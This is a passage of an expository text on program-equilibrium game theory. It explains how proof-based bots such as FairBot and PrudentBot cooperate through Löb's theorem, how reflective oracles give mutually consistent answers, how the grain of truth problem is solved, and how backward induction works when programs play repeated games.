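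A dictatorship loses nothing if even one citizen pays, so to deter one that occurs nearly all the time, all 99 citizens must have a real chance of detecting it together. Each citizen must therefore be very likely to detect it, so at common depths the citizens must simulate more deeply than the government. But a citizen who evades rarely is hard to punish, because the government's independent response seldom coincides with the evasion. The government must then detect such evasion about ten times as often as it occurs, so at rare depths it must simulate more deeply than the citizens. If every program stops with a constant probability at each step, the same side is more likely to reach every depth, and democracy with full tax payment cannot be an equilibrium. Other distributions meet both requirements. Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that could use them and conjecture what it would achieve.

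## Proving what the other program does instead of running it

The regress arises because a simulation contains a complete run of another program. A program can instead look for a proof of what its opponent does, which does not require running the opponent. For example, running a program that counts to a trillion and then cooperates takes over a trillion steps, but a reader can prove in a few lines that it ends by cooperating.

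### A FairBot that searches for proofs

Such a program needs a formal system, a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check every line of a proof. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. Programs and proofs have numerical codes, so claims about them become claims about numbers. Checking a proof always finishes, and the simplest way to find one is to check every text up to some length:

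```
proof-based FairBot with limit k, given the opponent's code:
    check every text of at most k characters
    if one is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with this program: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Barasz and colleagues credit the main result about this program to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

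The search covers finitely many texts, so the program halts against every opponent, including StallBot. The program defects against CooperateBot if k is 10, because no proof fits in ten characters, and cooperates once k is large enough for the simple proof that CooperateBot always cooperates. It defects against DefectBot whatever k is, as long as the formal system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, because such a system contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

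No opponent can exploit proof-based FairBot. It cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates, so it never gets 0 and no opponent gets 3. If two copies cooperate, each earns 2, and neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

### Why it seems that two copies must defect

Row's copy and Column's copy each cooperate only if they find a proof that the other cooperates. It seems that a proof of Column's cooperation would have to contain Column's proof of Row's cooperation, which would have to contain Row's proof of Column's, and so on without end, so no finite proof could exist. Both searches would then reach the limit and both programs would defect. Neither program has a clause that would let it cooperate first, as the random clause in ε-grounded FairBot does.

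Almost everyone finds this convincing. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, who all either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In later talks to about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science, around 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

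A proof that Column cooperates only has to show that Column's search succeeds, which means that a suitable proof exists. It doesn't have to reproduce the search. Mathematicians often prove that something exists without producing it. For example, they can prove that a huge number has a prime factor without finding one.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem that settles the question is due to the logician Martin Löb, who published it in 1955. Write □P for the statement "P has a proof in Peano Arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

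If □P → P has a proof in Peano Arithmetic, then P has a proof in Peano Arithmetic.

In words, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P itself.

Peano Arithmetic can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts Peano Arithmetic believes that whatever it proves is true, and so believes □P → P for every P. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If Peano Arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis.

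The standard argument for Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Just as Kleene's recursion theorem provides programs that use their own code, a similar result in logic provides a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then P". Suppose that □P → P has a proof. Then each of these lines has one too:

1. Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P), by the choice of Ψ.
2. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P), because a proof of Ψ and a proof of □Ψ combine into a proof of P.
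3. □Ψ → □□Ψ, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that the system can carry out.
4. □Ψ → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □Ψ → P, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. Ψ, from lines 1 and 5.
7. □Ψ, because the lines so far amount to a proof of Ψ.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

The argument takes eight lines. It involves no regress because Ψ refers to its own proof without containing it. Critch and colleagues find Ψ hard to relate to the programs and conjecture that there is a more direct argument, built from a proof that refers to itself as a whole ("this proof is a proof of P").

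### Two FairBots cooperate, line by line

To apply the theorem, let r stand for "Row's FairBot cooperates" and c for "Column's FairBot cooperates", and read ∧ as "and". Barasz and colleagues first ignore the limit on proof length. Each of the following lines then has a proof in Peano Arithmetic:

1. □c → r and □r → c. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. (□r ∧ □c) → (r ∧ c), from line 1.
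3. □(r ∧ c) → (□r ∧ □c), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(r ∧ c) → (r ∧ c), from lines 2 and 3.
5. r ∧ c, by Löb's theorem.

Since there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both searches succeed and each player earns 2.

Mutual defection also looked consistent with the two programs' rules, but there is no matching argument for it. Line 1 holds because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and FairBot has no rule that uses a proof of defection.

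CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that its opponent defects, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator. But two copies of CUPOD defect against each other and earn 1 each, while two copies of FairBot cooperate. The copies of CUPOD defect because a proof that both defect would make both defect, and by Löb's theorem this implies that they do.

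Line 1 depends only on how each program responds to a proof, so the two FairBots can have different comments or come from different programming languages. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both include a common core in which the argument works. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot assumes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the other assumes that it is inconsistent, and the two still cooperate.

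The argument extends to three players if each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other two do. A proof that all three cooperate would make all three cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies again. These programs don't run each other, so they avoid the branching runs that stop three ε-grounded FairBots from halting. Other games are harder, and Oesterheld noted in 2022 that neither the proof-based programs nor his own simulating ones were enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players.

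Critch and colleagues think human institutions could cooperate in the same way. Suppose each of two companies has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, and each inspects the other's rules and staff. They could then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. Once both have read it, their own policies make the prediction come true, even though nothing in the document enforces it.

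### PrudentBot

Like ε-grounded FairBot, proof-based FairBot earns 2 from CooperateBot when it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a test to avoid this:

```
PrudentBot, given the opponent's code:
    cooperate if both of these statements have proofs:
        the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot   (in Peano Arithmetic)
        the opponent defects against DefectBot    (in Peano Arithmetic + 1)
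    otherwise: defect
```

CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and earns 3.

Peano Arithmetic + 1 is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction. PrudentBot needs this axiom to recognise a FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires showing that Peano Arithmetic contains no such proof. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that even one statement has no proof also shows that the system is consistent.

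Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it follows from Löb's theorem. If P is a contradiction, then □P → P means that P has no proof, and therefore that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a proof of □P → P would yield a proof of P. So if PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it could not prove that a FairBot or another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

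The extra axiom lets the stronger system prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Peano Arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, so if it is consistent, it does not also prove that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation therefore fails, and FairBot defects. Peano Arithmetic can confirm that this proof exists in the stronger system, because that only requires checking a finite text. This settles the second test, so PrudentBot's action depends only on the first, and Löb's theorem applies as it did for two FairBots.

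| Opponent | Proof-based FairBot's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| proof-based FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot-1 | 2 | 1 |

PrudentBot makes no random draws, so its copies always pass the test, unlike copies of the simulation-based version. The last row shows a drawback of the test. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, and FairBot-1 copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot, so FairBot-1 defects against PrudentBot and both earn 1.

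Barasz and colleagues study "modal agents", whose actions depend only on what can be proved about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler programs. They show that a modal agent must test its opponent against a third program if it is to achieve cooperation with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot.

The same limit on proving consistency determines what happens when FairBot meets ContraryBot, a pair with no consistent outcome. ContraryBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot would cooperate only if it found a proof that ContraryBot's search fails, and Peano Arithmetic contains no such proof, so FairBot defects. ContraryBot finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0. Both programs now have a definite action, but FairBot has failed to prove that ContraryBot cooperates.

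### Why a limit on proof length still allows cooperation

No real program can search all proofs, since there are infinitely many. A fixed step limit prevented FairBots from determining anything about each other, so one might expect a limit on proof length to do the same.

Critch's main result, which appeared in a journal in 2019, is a version of Löb's theorem with such a limit. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If there is a proof that

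□ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k,

then there is a threshold above which p(k) holds for every k, and this too has a proof. For two FairBots, p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". If a proof of p(k) fits within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. Two FairBots therefore cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

The limit does so little harm because a proof about a long search can be short. In simulation, raising the step limit also lengthens the run being simulated. But a single proof shows that FairBots cooperate for every k above the threshold, and its length of N characters does not depend on k. Applying it to a particular k takes one more line containing that number. Critch puts the total at about 2N + log₂k characters plus a constant, so doubling k adds only one digit. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, writing k takes 333 binary digits, while the search allows proofs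 of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

Below the threshold, two FairBots may find no proof and defect. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists without giving its value.

The two programs can also have different limits and different code. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation can be proved within its limit, and if that limit rises with the length of the opponent's code. The limit rises because a proof about a long program may have to quote that program. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if both limits are high enough.

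### FairBot against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when proof-based FairBot meets CUPOD with the same limit. They conjectured that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. They pointed out that the symmetry between the two programs does not prove that they act differently. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code gives CUPOD's code, but the swap does not change the proof checker. Proofs about cooperation might be slightly shorter than proofs about defection, in which case one search could succeed while the other reached the limit without finding a proof.

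Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026) close this gap with a formal system that treats the two actions alike. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They measure a proof's length in symbols. Swapping the two action symbols throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

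The names of programs in these proofs must also change when the action symbols are swapped. An ordinary code number would stay the same and so would still name the old program. Duclaux and colleagues build each name partly from the action symbols, so the swap turns FairBot's name into CUPOD's.

The outcome then follows in four steps:

1. FairBot searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with FairBot". CUPOD searches for a proof of "FairBot defects against CUPOD". Swapping the actions turns each statement into the other, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail.
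2. If both succeed, FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. This is impossible, because FairBot would have found a proof of something false.
3. So both searches fail.
4. FairBot plays its default action, "defect", and CUPOD plays its own, "cooperate". FairBot earns 3 and CUPOD earns 0.

This holds for every limit k, but only for formal systems with the required symmetry.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example from the earlier paper. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. It defects against every opponent once its limit is high enough, although Critch and colleagues gave it as an easy exercise that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. An if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement it searches for. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. By Löb's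 theorem, a proof that it defects therefore exists, whatever the opponent does.

### Checking the results by computer

Mistakes of this kind are a reason to have a computer check the arguments. Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. The work contains about 11,000 theorems in 159,000 lines and took about two months. Language models wrote most of it, but this doesn't affect the proofs' validity because Lean checks each one. Readers still have to judge whether the definitions describe the intended programs, and Duclaux and colleagues reduce the number they need to check to ten.

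About 96,000 of the lines prove a bound on the length of the proof the system needs to confirm one of its own proofs. Löb's argument relies on such confirmations (line 3 above), and their length matters when proofs have a length limit. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of the confirming proof is at most proportional to that of the original. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in the original's length. This is enough because the argument only needs to confirm proofs that are tiny compared with k, so the confirmations still fit within the limit.

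They then consider every pairing of twelve programs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. They determine the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings. For the other nine, they prove what would happen in each possible case but cannot tell which case holds.

### When a program must prove that a search fails

The nine undecided pairings all depend on whether a short proof can establish that some search fails. In one, FairBot plays a program that defects against the exact text of CUPOD and cooperates with everyone else. The program identifies CUPOD by searching for a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent's text is the same as CUPOD's. Against FairBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the program will cooperate, and such a proof must show that a search through all proofs of at most k characters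 fails. If one exists, both players earn 2; otherwise FairBot defects against a cooperator and earns 3.

Going through every text and confirming that none is a proof would always work, but writing this out takes far more than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues use another program to show that no shortcut works in every case:

```
search for a proof of at most k characters that this program defects
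if there is one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proof would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. A proof that the search fails would also prove that the program defects, so it must be longer than k characters. Otherwise the search would have found it.

The undecided pairings are connected to an unsolved problem in logic. For each number n, the formal system can prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that the number of symbols this proof needs is at least some fixed positive power of n, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough. If FairBot's search succeeded in the example above, about n symbols would be enough.

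PrudentBot has the same problem. The version without limits avoids it by using a stronger proof system. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to programs with suitable limits, but Critch and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough for this. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that uses the limit k for both tests. It cooperates with its copy and with FairBot if there are short proofs that a search fails. Otherwise it defects against both, and each player earns 1. FairBot cooperates with its own copy either way, because that requires only a proof that a search succeeds.

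### The cost of searching and opponents that resist proof

Even when a short proof exists, finding it by checking every possible text is impractical, because an alphabet of only two symbols gives more than 10³⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes much less computation for this reason. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search does not affect the theorem. If both programs check the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

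This reply is correct, but it gives up some of the robustness that made proofs attractive. A stored proof applies to particular ways of writing the two programs, so people who work separately may store proofs that don't apply to each other's code. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the programs may differ. They propose guiding the search with methods from existing proof software, and conjecture that two FairBots could then cooperate on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what the programs would do instead of running the searches, which they call computationally impractical.

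A faster search would not help with opponents whose code is hard to analyse. Suppose an opponent always cooperates with FairBot, but its code is so complicated that no proof of this fits within the limit. FairBot defects, and the opponent gets 0. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives players a reason to write programs that others can easily verify. That incentive works only if players are able to write such programs. Duclaux and colleagues name the gap between their small programs and large neural networks as a main obstacle to applying the theory. A large network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and reading them does not reveal a simple rule.

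Simulation has a clear advantage against such an opponent, since running a network once shows what it outputs. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the program does. But a written record of the run needs at least one line per step, so it may not fit within the limit. There is also no such record if the opponent is waiting for FairBot's answer, the case Löb's theorem handles.

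Proof search can also work when programs choose at random. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When q is at least one half and the limit on the proof search is high enough, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.99, that is at least 98%.

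Proof works best when programs are short, clearly written and likely to respond to each other. Cooperation then survives rewriting, and no opponent can exploit it. This security is of little use with long or opaque programs, because FairBot would find few proofs and would mostly defect.

### Proof-based programs against ε-grounded FairBot

Two players who both want a robust program might still choose different methods. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that proof-based FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Let e stand for "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates". These lines all have proofs:

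1. □e → proof-based FairBot cooperates, because it has found the proof it was looking for.
2. Proof-based FairBot cooperates → e, because ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies it.
3. □e → e, from lines 1 and 2.
4. e, by Löb's theorem.

Proof-based FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and each player earns 2. According to the note, playing against ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself. The random clause causes no difficulty because the proof only has to consider two cases, one where the program stops at once and one where it does not.

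The note also covers CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When the opponent is ε-grounded FairBot, this statement follows directly from the opponent's code, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs a small change because ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so no sound system can prove that it always defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.99 when ε = 0.01. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and earns 1.02, while ε-grounded FairBot earns 0.99.

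With that change, any two of these four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium, as long as ε is above zero and small enough (at most ½ under the standard payoffs). CliqueBot defects against all four, and they defect against it, except when ε-grounded FairBot cooperates at random.

The note ignores limits on proof length for simplicity, so it doesn't address how much computation these matches would take. Unless it stops at once, ε-grounded FairBot runs proof-based FairBot, including its whole search for a proof.

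## Oracles that give mutually consistent answers

Simulation and proof search are both procedures that a program has to finish before it can act. One can instead treat the two programs' rules as a system of equations and look for values that satisfy all of them. Naive FairBot and ContraryBot, for example, have no consistent outcome in definite actions. Let x be the probability that FairBot cooperates and y the probability that ContraryBot does. If FairBot matches its opponent's probability and ContraryBot reverses it, then

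x = y and y = 1 − x,

so x = y = ½. Running the two programs would never produce this answer.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a device that would give programs access to such solutions. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions in one step, including questions that no program could settle by itself. A halting oracle, which reports whether any ordinary program halts, would not be enough here. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a program with one can predict ordinary programs but cannot in general predict another program that also has one. Both players want to use the oracle, so it has to answer questions about programs that use it. The paper calls an oracle that can do this reflective.

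### What the oracle answers

A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and may call the oracle itself. Let the output 1 stand for cooperation and 0 for defection. If M halts with probability 1, the oracle follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is "no".
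- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of "yes".

The oracle answers each call afresh at random, but the chance of "yes" for a given question never changes. A program can choose p so that each question halves the range of possible probabilities, so ten questions locate M's probability to within about a thousandth.

If M may run forever, the oracle's rules are weaker. It must answer "yes" if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and "no" if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may give either answer. StallBot never outputs anything, so the oracle can treat it as cooperating with any probability. A FairBot that relies on the oracle therefore halts against StallBot, but it may cooperate, and it then earns 0 if the game's rules count a stalled program as a defector.

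### Why random answers remove the contradiction

Consider a program L that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for it:

```
ask whether L outputs 1 with probability above ½
if "yes": output 0
if "no": output 1
```

The oracle is wrong if it always answers "yes", because L then always outputs 0, and wrong if it always answers "no", because L then always outputs 1. It has to answer "yes" exactly half the time. L then outputs 1 with probability ½, the case in which the oracle may answer randomly. If L asks about 0.3 instead of ½, the oracle has to answer "yes" 70% of the time, and L then outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

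Diagonal arguments work by reversing a definite prediction, but reversing a fair coin toss gives another fair coin toss. L also can't find its own exact probability and then contradict it. It can only narrow the range, because the oracle may answer a question about the exact value randomly.

### Why such an oracle exists

These examples deal with one program at a time, whereas a reflective oracle has to satisfy the rules for every program at once. The existence proof starts from an arbitrary table that lists a chance of "yes" for every question and a probability of outputting 1 for every program. It then corrects the table as follows:

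1. For each program, look at its first step. If the program halts there, enter 0 or 1 according to its output. If it tosses a coin or calls the oracle, enter the average of the old values for the two possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities. After any other step, copy the old value for the rest of the run.
2. For each question, enter 1 if the program's old value is above p and 0 if it is below p. If it equals p, any entry will do.

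A table describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own corrections. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires that every table have at least one correction and that any average of two corrections of a table also be a correction of it. It also requires that if a sequence of tables approaches a limit, and a sequence of their corrections does too, the second limit be a correction of the first.

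These conditions hold because the oracle is free to answer at random. For L, the correction is 1 if the chance of "yes" is below ½ and 0 if it is above ½. At ½ every entry is permissible, so ½ is its own correction. If the entry there had to be 0 or 1, no value would be its own correction.

For a finite set of questions, an ordinary game can replace Kakutani's theorem. Suppose there are n questions, the programs in them ask only those questions, and each program makes at most B calls. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, and show that any Nash equilibrium of it gives consistent answers.

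### A matching program against an opposing one

The oracle answers only "yes" or "no". Suppose FairBot and ContraryBot each ask whether their opponent cooperates with probability above ½. FairBot cooperates if the answer is "yes", and ContraryBot cooperates if it is "no".

1. Suppose ContraryBot cooperates with probability above ½. Then FairBot always gets "yes" and cooperates, so ContraryBot always gets "yes" and defects, which contradicts the assumption.
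2. Suppose ContraryBot cooperates with probability below ½. Then FairBot always defects, so ContraryBot always cooperates, which is another contradiction.
3. So ContraryBot cooperates with probability exactly ½, which means that it gets a random answer about FairBot.
4. The oracle answers at random only when the probability equals the value in the question, so FairBot also cooperates with probability ½.

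Random stopping came close to this result, giving 50.25% and 49.75% when ε = 0.01. The two programs' calls are independent, so all four outcomes are equally likely and each player earns 1.5 on average.

### How players with an oracle reach Nash equilibria

A player can also use the oracle to find a best reply. Fallenstein and colleagues scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. For a player with actions 1 and 0, let u(1) and u(0) be the average payoffs when the other programs stay as they are. The player's program describes a second program, E, that outputs 1 with probability

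(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

E outputs 1 with probability above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The player's program queries the oracle on whether the probability is above ½, and plays 1 on "yes" and 0 on "no". If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, since either action is a best reply.

E includes a run of the opponent's program, but this causes no regress because the opponent's program calls the oracle just once and then acts. In matching pennies, the rule makes the first player's program behave like the FairBot above and the second player's like ContraryBot. Each shows heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

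In general, when all players use this rule, each program plays a best reply to the others, so together they play a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. Game theory usually introduces players and their random choices as separate assumptions, but here the players are ordinary programs in an environment, and the oracle supplies the randomness.

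### The grain of truth problem

The programs so far could refer to each other exactly, but a similar circle arises when players must learn about each other over a long game. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might use, updates these probabilities during play, and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players approach a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game, provided each gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do.

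This condition is hard to meet, because the other players are playing best replies to their own beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that meets it. Each strategy cooperates until some set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. This is no longer true if the class includes tit-for-tat. Including every computable strategy doesn't help either, because a best reply to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable. Adding that reply to the class changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best replies again.

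Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program can compute with one shared reflective oracle. A belief over this class is a weighted average of its members. Some programs in the average may never halt, but the oracle assigns them definite probabilities, so a program with the oracle can work with the whole average. It can then find a best action by asking the oracle further questions, as before. The class therefore contains best replies to beliefs about its own members.

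In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and supplied the missing proof. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players who share the oracle eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

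An earlier theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule this out. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each payoff, so that players are almost never exactly indifferent between two actions. In matching pennies, the players then never randomise, and each could exploit the other if it predicted correctly. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their model doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They also argue that the oracle has enough freedom over programs that never halt to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

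If the players do not know what game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players in matching pennies who each believe that if they depart from a fixed routine, they will probably get a payoff of 0 forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins ⅔ of the time and the second ⅓, and neither ever tries anything else, although the second could win every round. With Thompson sampling, each player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then draws again. The players then experiment enough to all approach best replies, even in an unknown game.

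### An oracle that no program can compute

No program computes a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a procedure that approximates one in the limit. At stage k, the procedure gives provisional answers to the first k questions. Each answer is a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The procedure runs the programs for k steps and checks whether any answer already breaks the rules. If it cannot extend its answers to the next stage, it goes back and changes earlier ones. It goes back to each stage only finitely often, so the answers converge.

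But there is no general way to tell how close the current answers are, and a player in a program game must eventually act. The finite construction is more useful here. FairBot and ContraryBot ask only two questions between them, with one call each, so a game with six players gives consistent answers. An organiser could supply an oracle for programs this simple, but not for arbitrary programs, because no procedure can always determine which questions a program will ask.

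### Choosing among several oracles

The rules for a reflective oracle do not determine all its answers. If both players submit the FairBot that asks about ½, there are three solutions: both always cooperate, both always defect, or each cooperates half the time. The average payoffs are 2, 1 and 1.5, respectively. A reflective oracle exists for each solution. If Row used an oracle that gives the first solution and Column used one that gives the second, Row would cooperate, Column would defect, and Row would get 0.

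Ordinary game theory has the same difficulty when a game has several equilibria. Here, the choice of equilibrium is implicit in the assumption that all players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it might suit people who share a culture.

In some cases, a programmer can avoid the problem by writing a program that leaves the oracle no choice. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can use the oracle to draw a random output with another program's probabilities, without running that program. Suppose ε-grounded FairBot draws its opponent's output this way instead of running the opponent. For two copies, the equations are

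x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x,

and their only solution is x = y = 1. Every reflective oracle then leads to full cooperation. The program also halts against StallBot and against an opponent that runs it twice, both of which could stop the simulating version from halting.

### Mutual defection and agents that predict themselves

In the prisoner's dilemma, players who reach a Nash equilibrium of the base game both defect. After dividing the standard payoffs by 3, cooperating yields ⅓ less than defecting, whatever the opponent does. E therefore outputs 1 with probability (−⅓ + 1)/2 = ⅓, the oracle answers "no", and the player defects. Under the standard payoffs, two players who can predict each other perfectly earn 1 each, while two CliqueBots earn 2 each without predicting anything.

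The best-reply rule is the cause, because the FairBot with the random clause cooperates using the same oracle. The rule compares a player's two actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. It therefore follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, change this rule. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will do. Suppose an agent thinks its opponent will match its choice with probability s, whether it cooperates or defects. Under the standard payoffs, it expects 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s from defecting, so it cooperates if s is above ¾. Against an identical copy, s = 1, so the agent cooperates.

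These agents do not read each other's code, so they need another basis for their beliefs about similarity. Meulemans and colleagues start them with beliefs that favour worlds with short descriptions, and a world in which two agents follow the same rule has a shorter description than one in which each follows its own. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such beliefs always include some connection between an agent's behaviour and its environment, but this does not guarantee that s will exceed ¾ in a particular game. The agents converge to what the researchers call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, though those beliefs can remain wrong about actions that no agent takes.

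The agents also face the grain of truth problem, since each predicts a world that contains itself. Meulemans and colleagues solve it in two ways, with reflective oracles and with a new oracle called the reflective universal inductor. The new oracle answers questions about a single predictor, which is a weighted average over programs that can themselves call the oracle. Programs that never halt add nothing to the predictor's predictions, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them any behaviour. With the new oracle, however, all agents must start with the same beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists but leave open whether the starting beliefs determine it uniquely.

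## Repeated games between programs

In every game so far, the programs play the base game once. They can also play it repeatedly, with each program receiving the opponent's source code and a record of all earlier rounds before it acts. Players in ordinary repeated games have only the record, and whether that is enough to support cooperation depends on what they know about when the game will end.

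### Backward induction

Suppose two players who cannot read each other's code play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, and both know the number of rounds. Both defect in round 100, because no later round is left for punishment. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens before it, a defection in round 99 can't be punished either, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each player ends up with 100 instead of the 200 that full cooperation would have given.

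Threats to punish defection do not help the players cooperate. If a pair of strategies sometimes leads to cooperation, there is a last round in which it does. A player who cooperates in that round would gain 1 by defecting, and the opponent cannot punish this later because both players were going to defect in all the remaining rounds anyway. Defection in all 100 rounds is therefore the only equilibrium outcome, as Kovarik and colleagues note.

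*Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) concludes that there is no reason to cooperate with someone who is indifferent to the previous round, and that any explanation of cooperation must involve the history of play. This holds when players see only past actions. But ε-grounded FairBot ignores past rounds and still gives its opponent a reason to cooperate, because it responds to the opponent's code.

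### Settling the last round by code

A natural way to stop the unravelling is to play tit for tat and switch to ε-grounded FairBot in the last round:

```
before the last round: play tit for tat
in the last round: play ε-grounded FairBot, giving the simulated opponent
    the history so far as well as own code
```

With ε = 0.01, defecting in the last round now earns 1.02, while cooperating earns 2. However, this program only moves the problem back one round. Its last action depends on what the opponent does in the last round and not on what happened before, so Column can defect in the second-last round, cooperate in the last one and earn 3 + 2 instead of 2 + 2.

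Play in the last round therefore has to depend on the history as well as the code. Suppose Row's program defects if Column defected in the previous round, and otherwise plays ε-grounded FairBot. The table gives Column's total payoff in a three-round game with ε = 0.01, where C is cooperation and D is defection.

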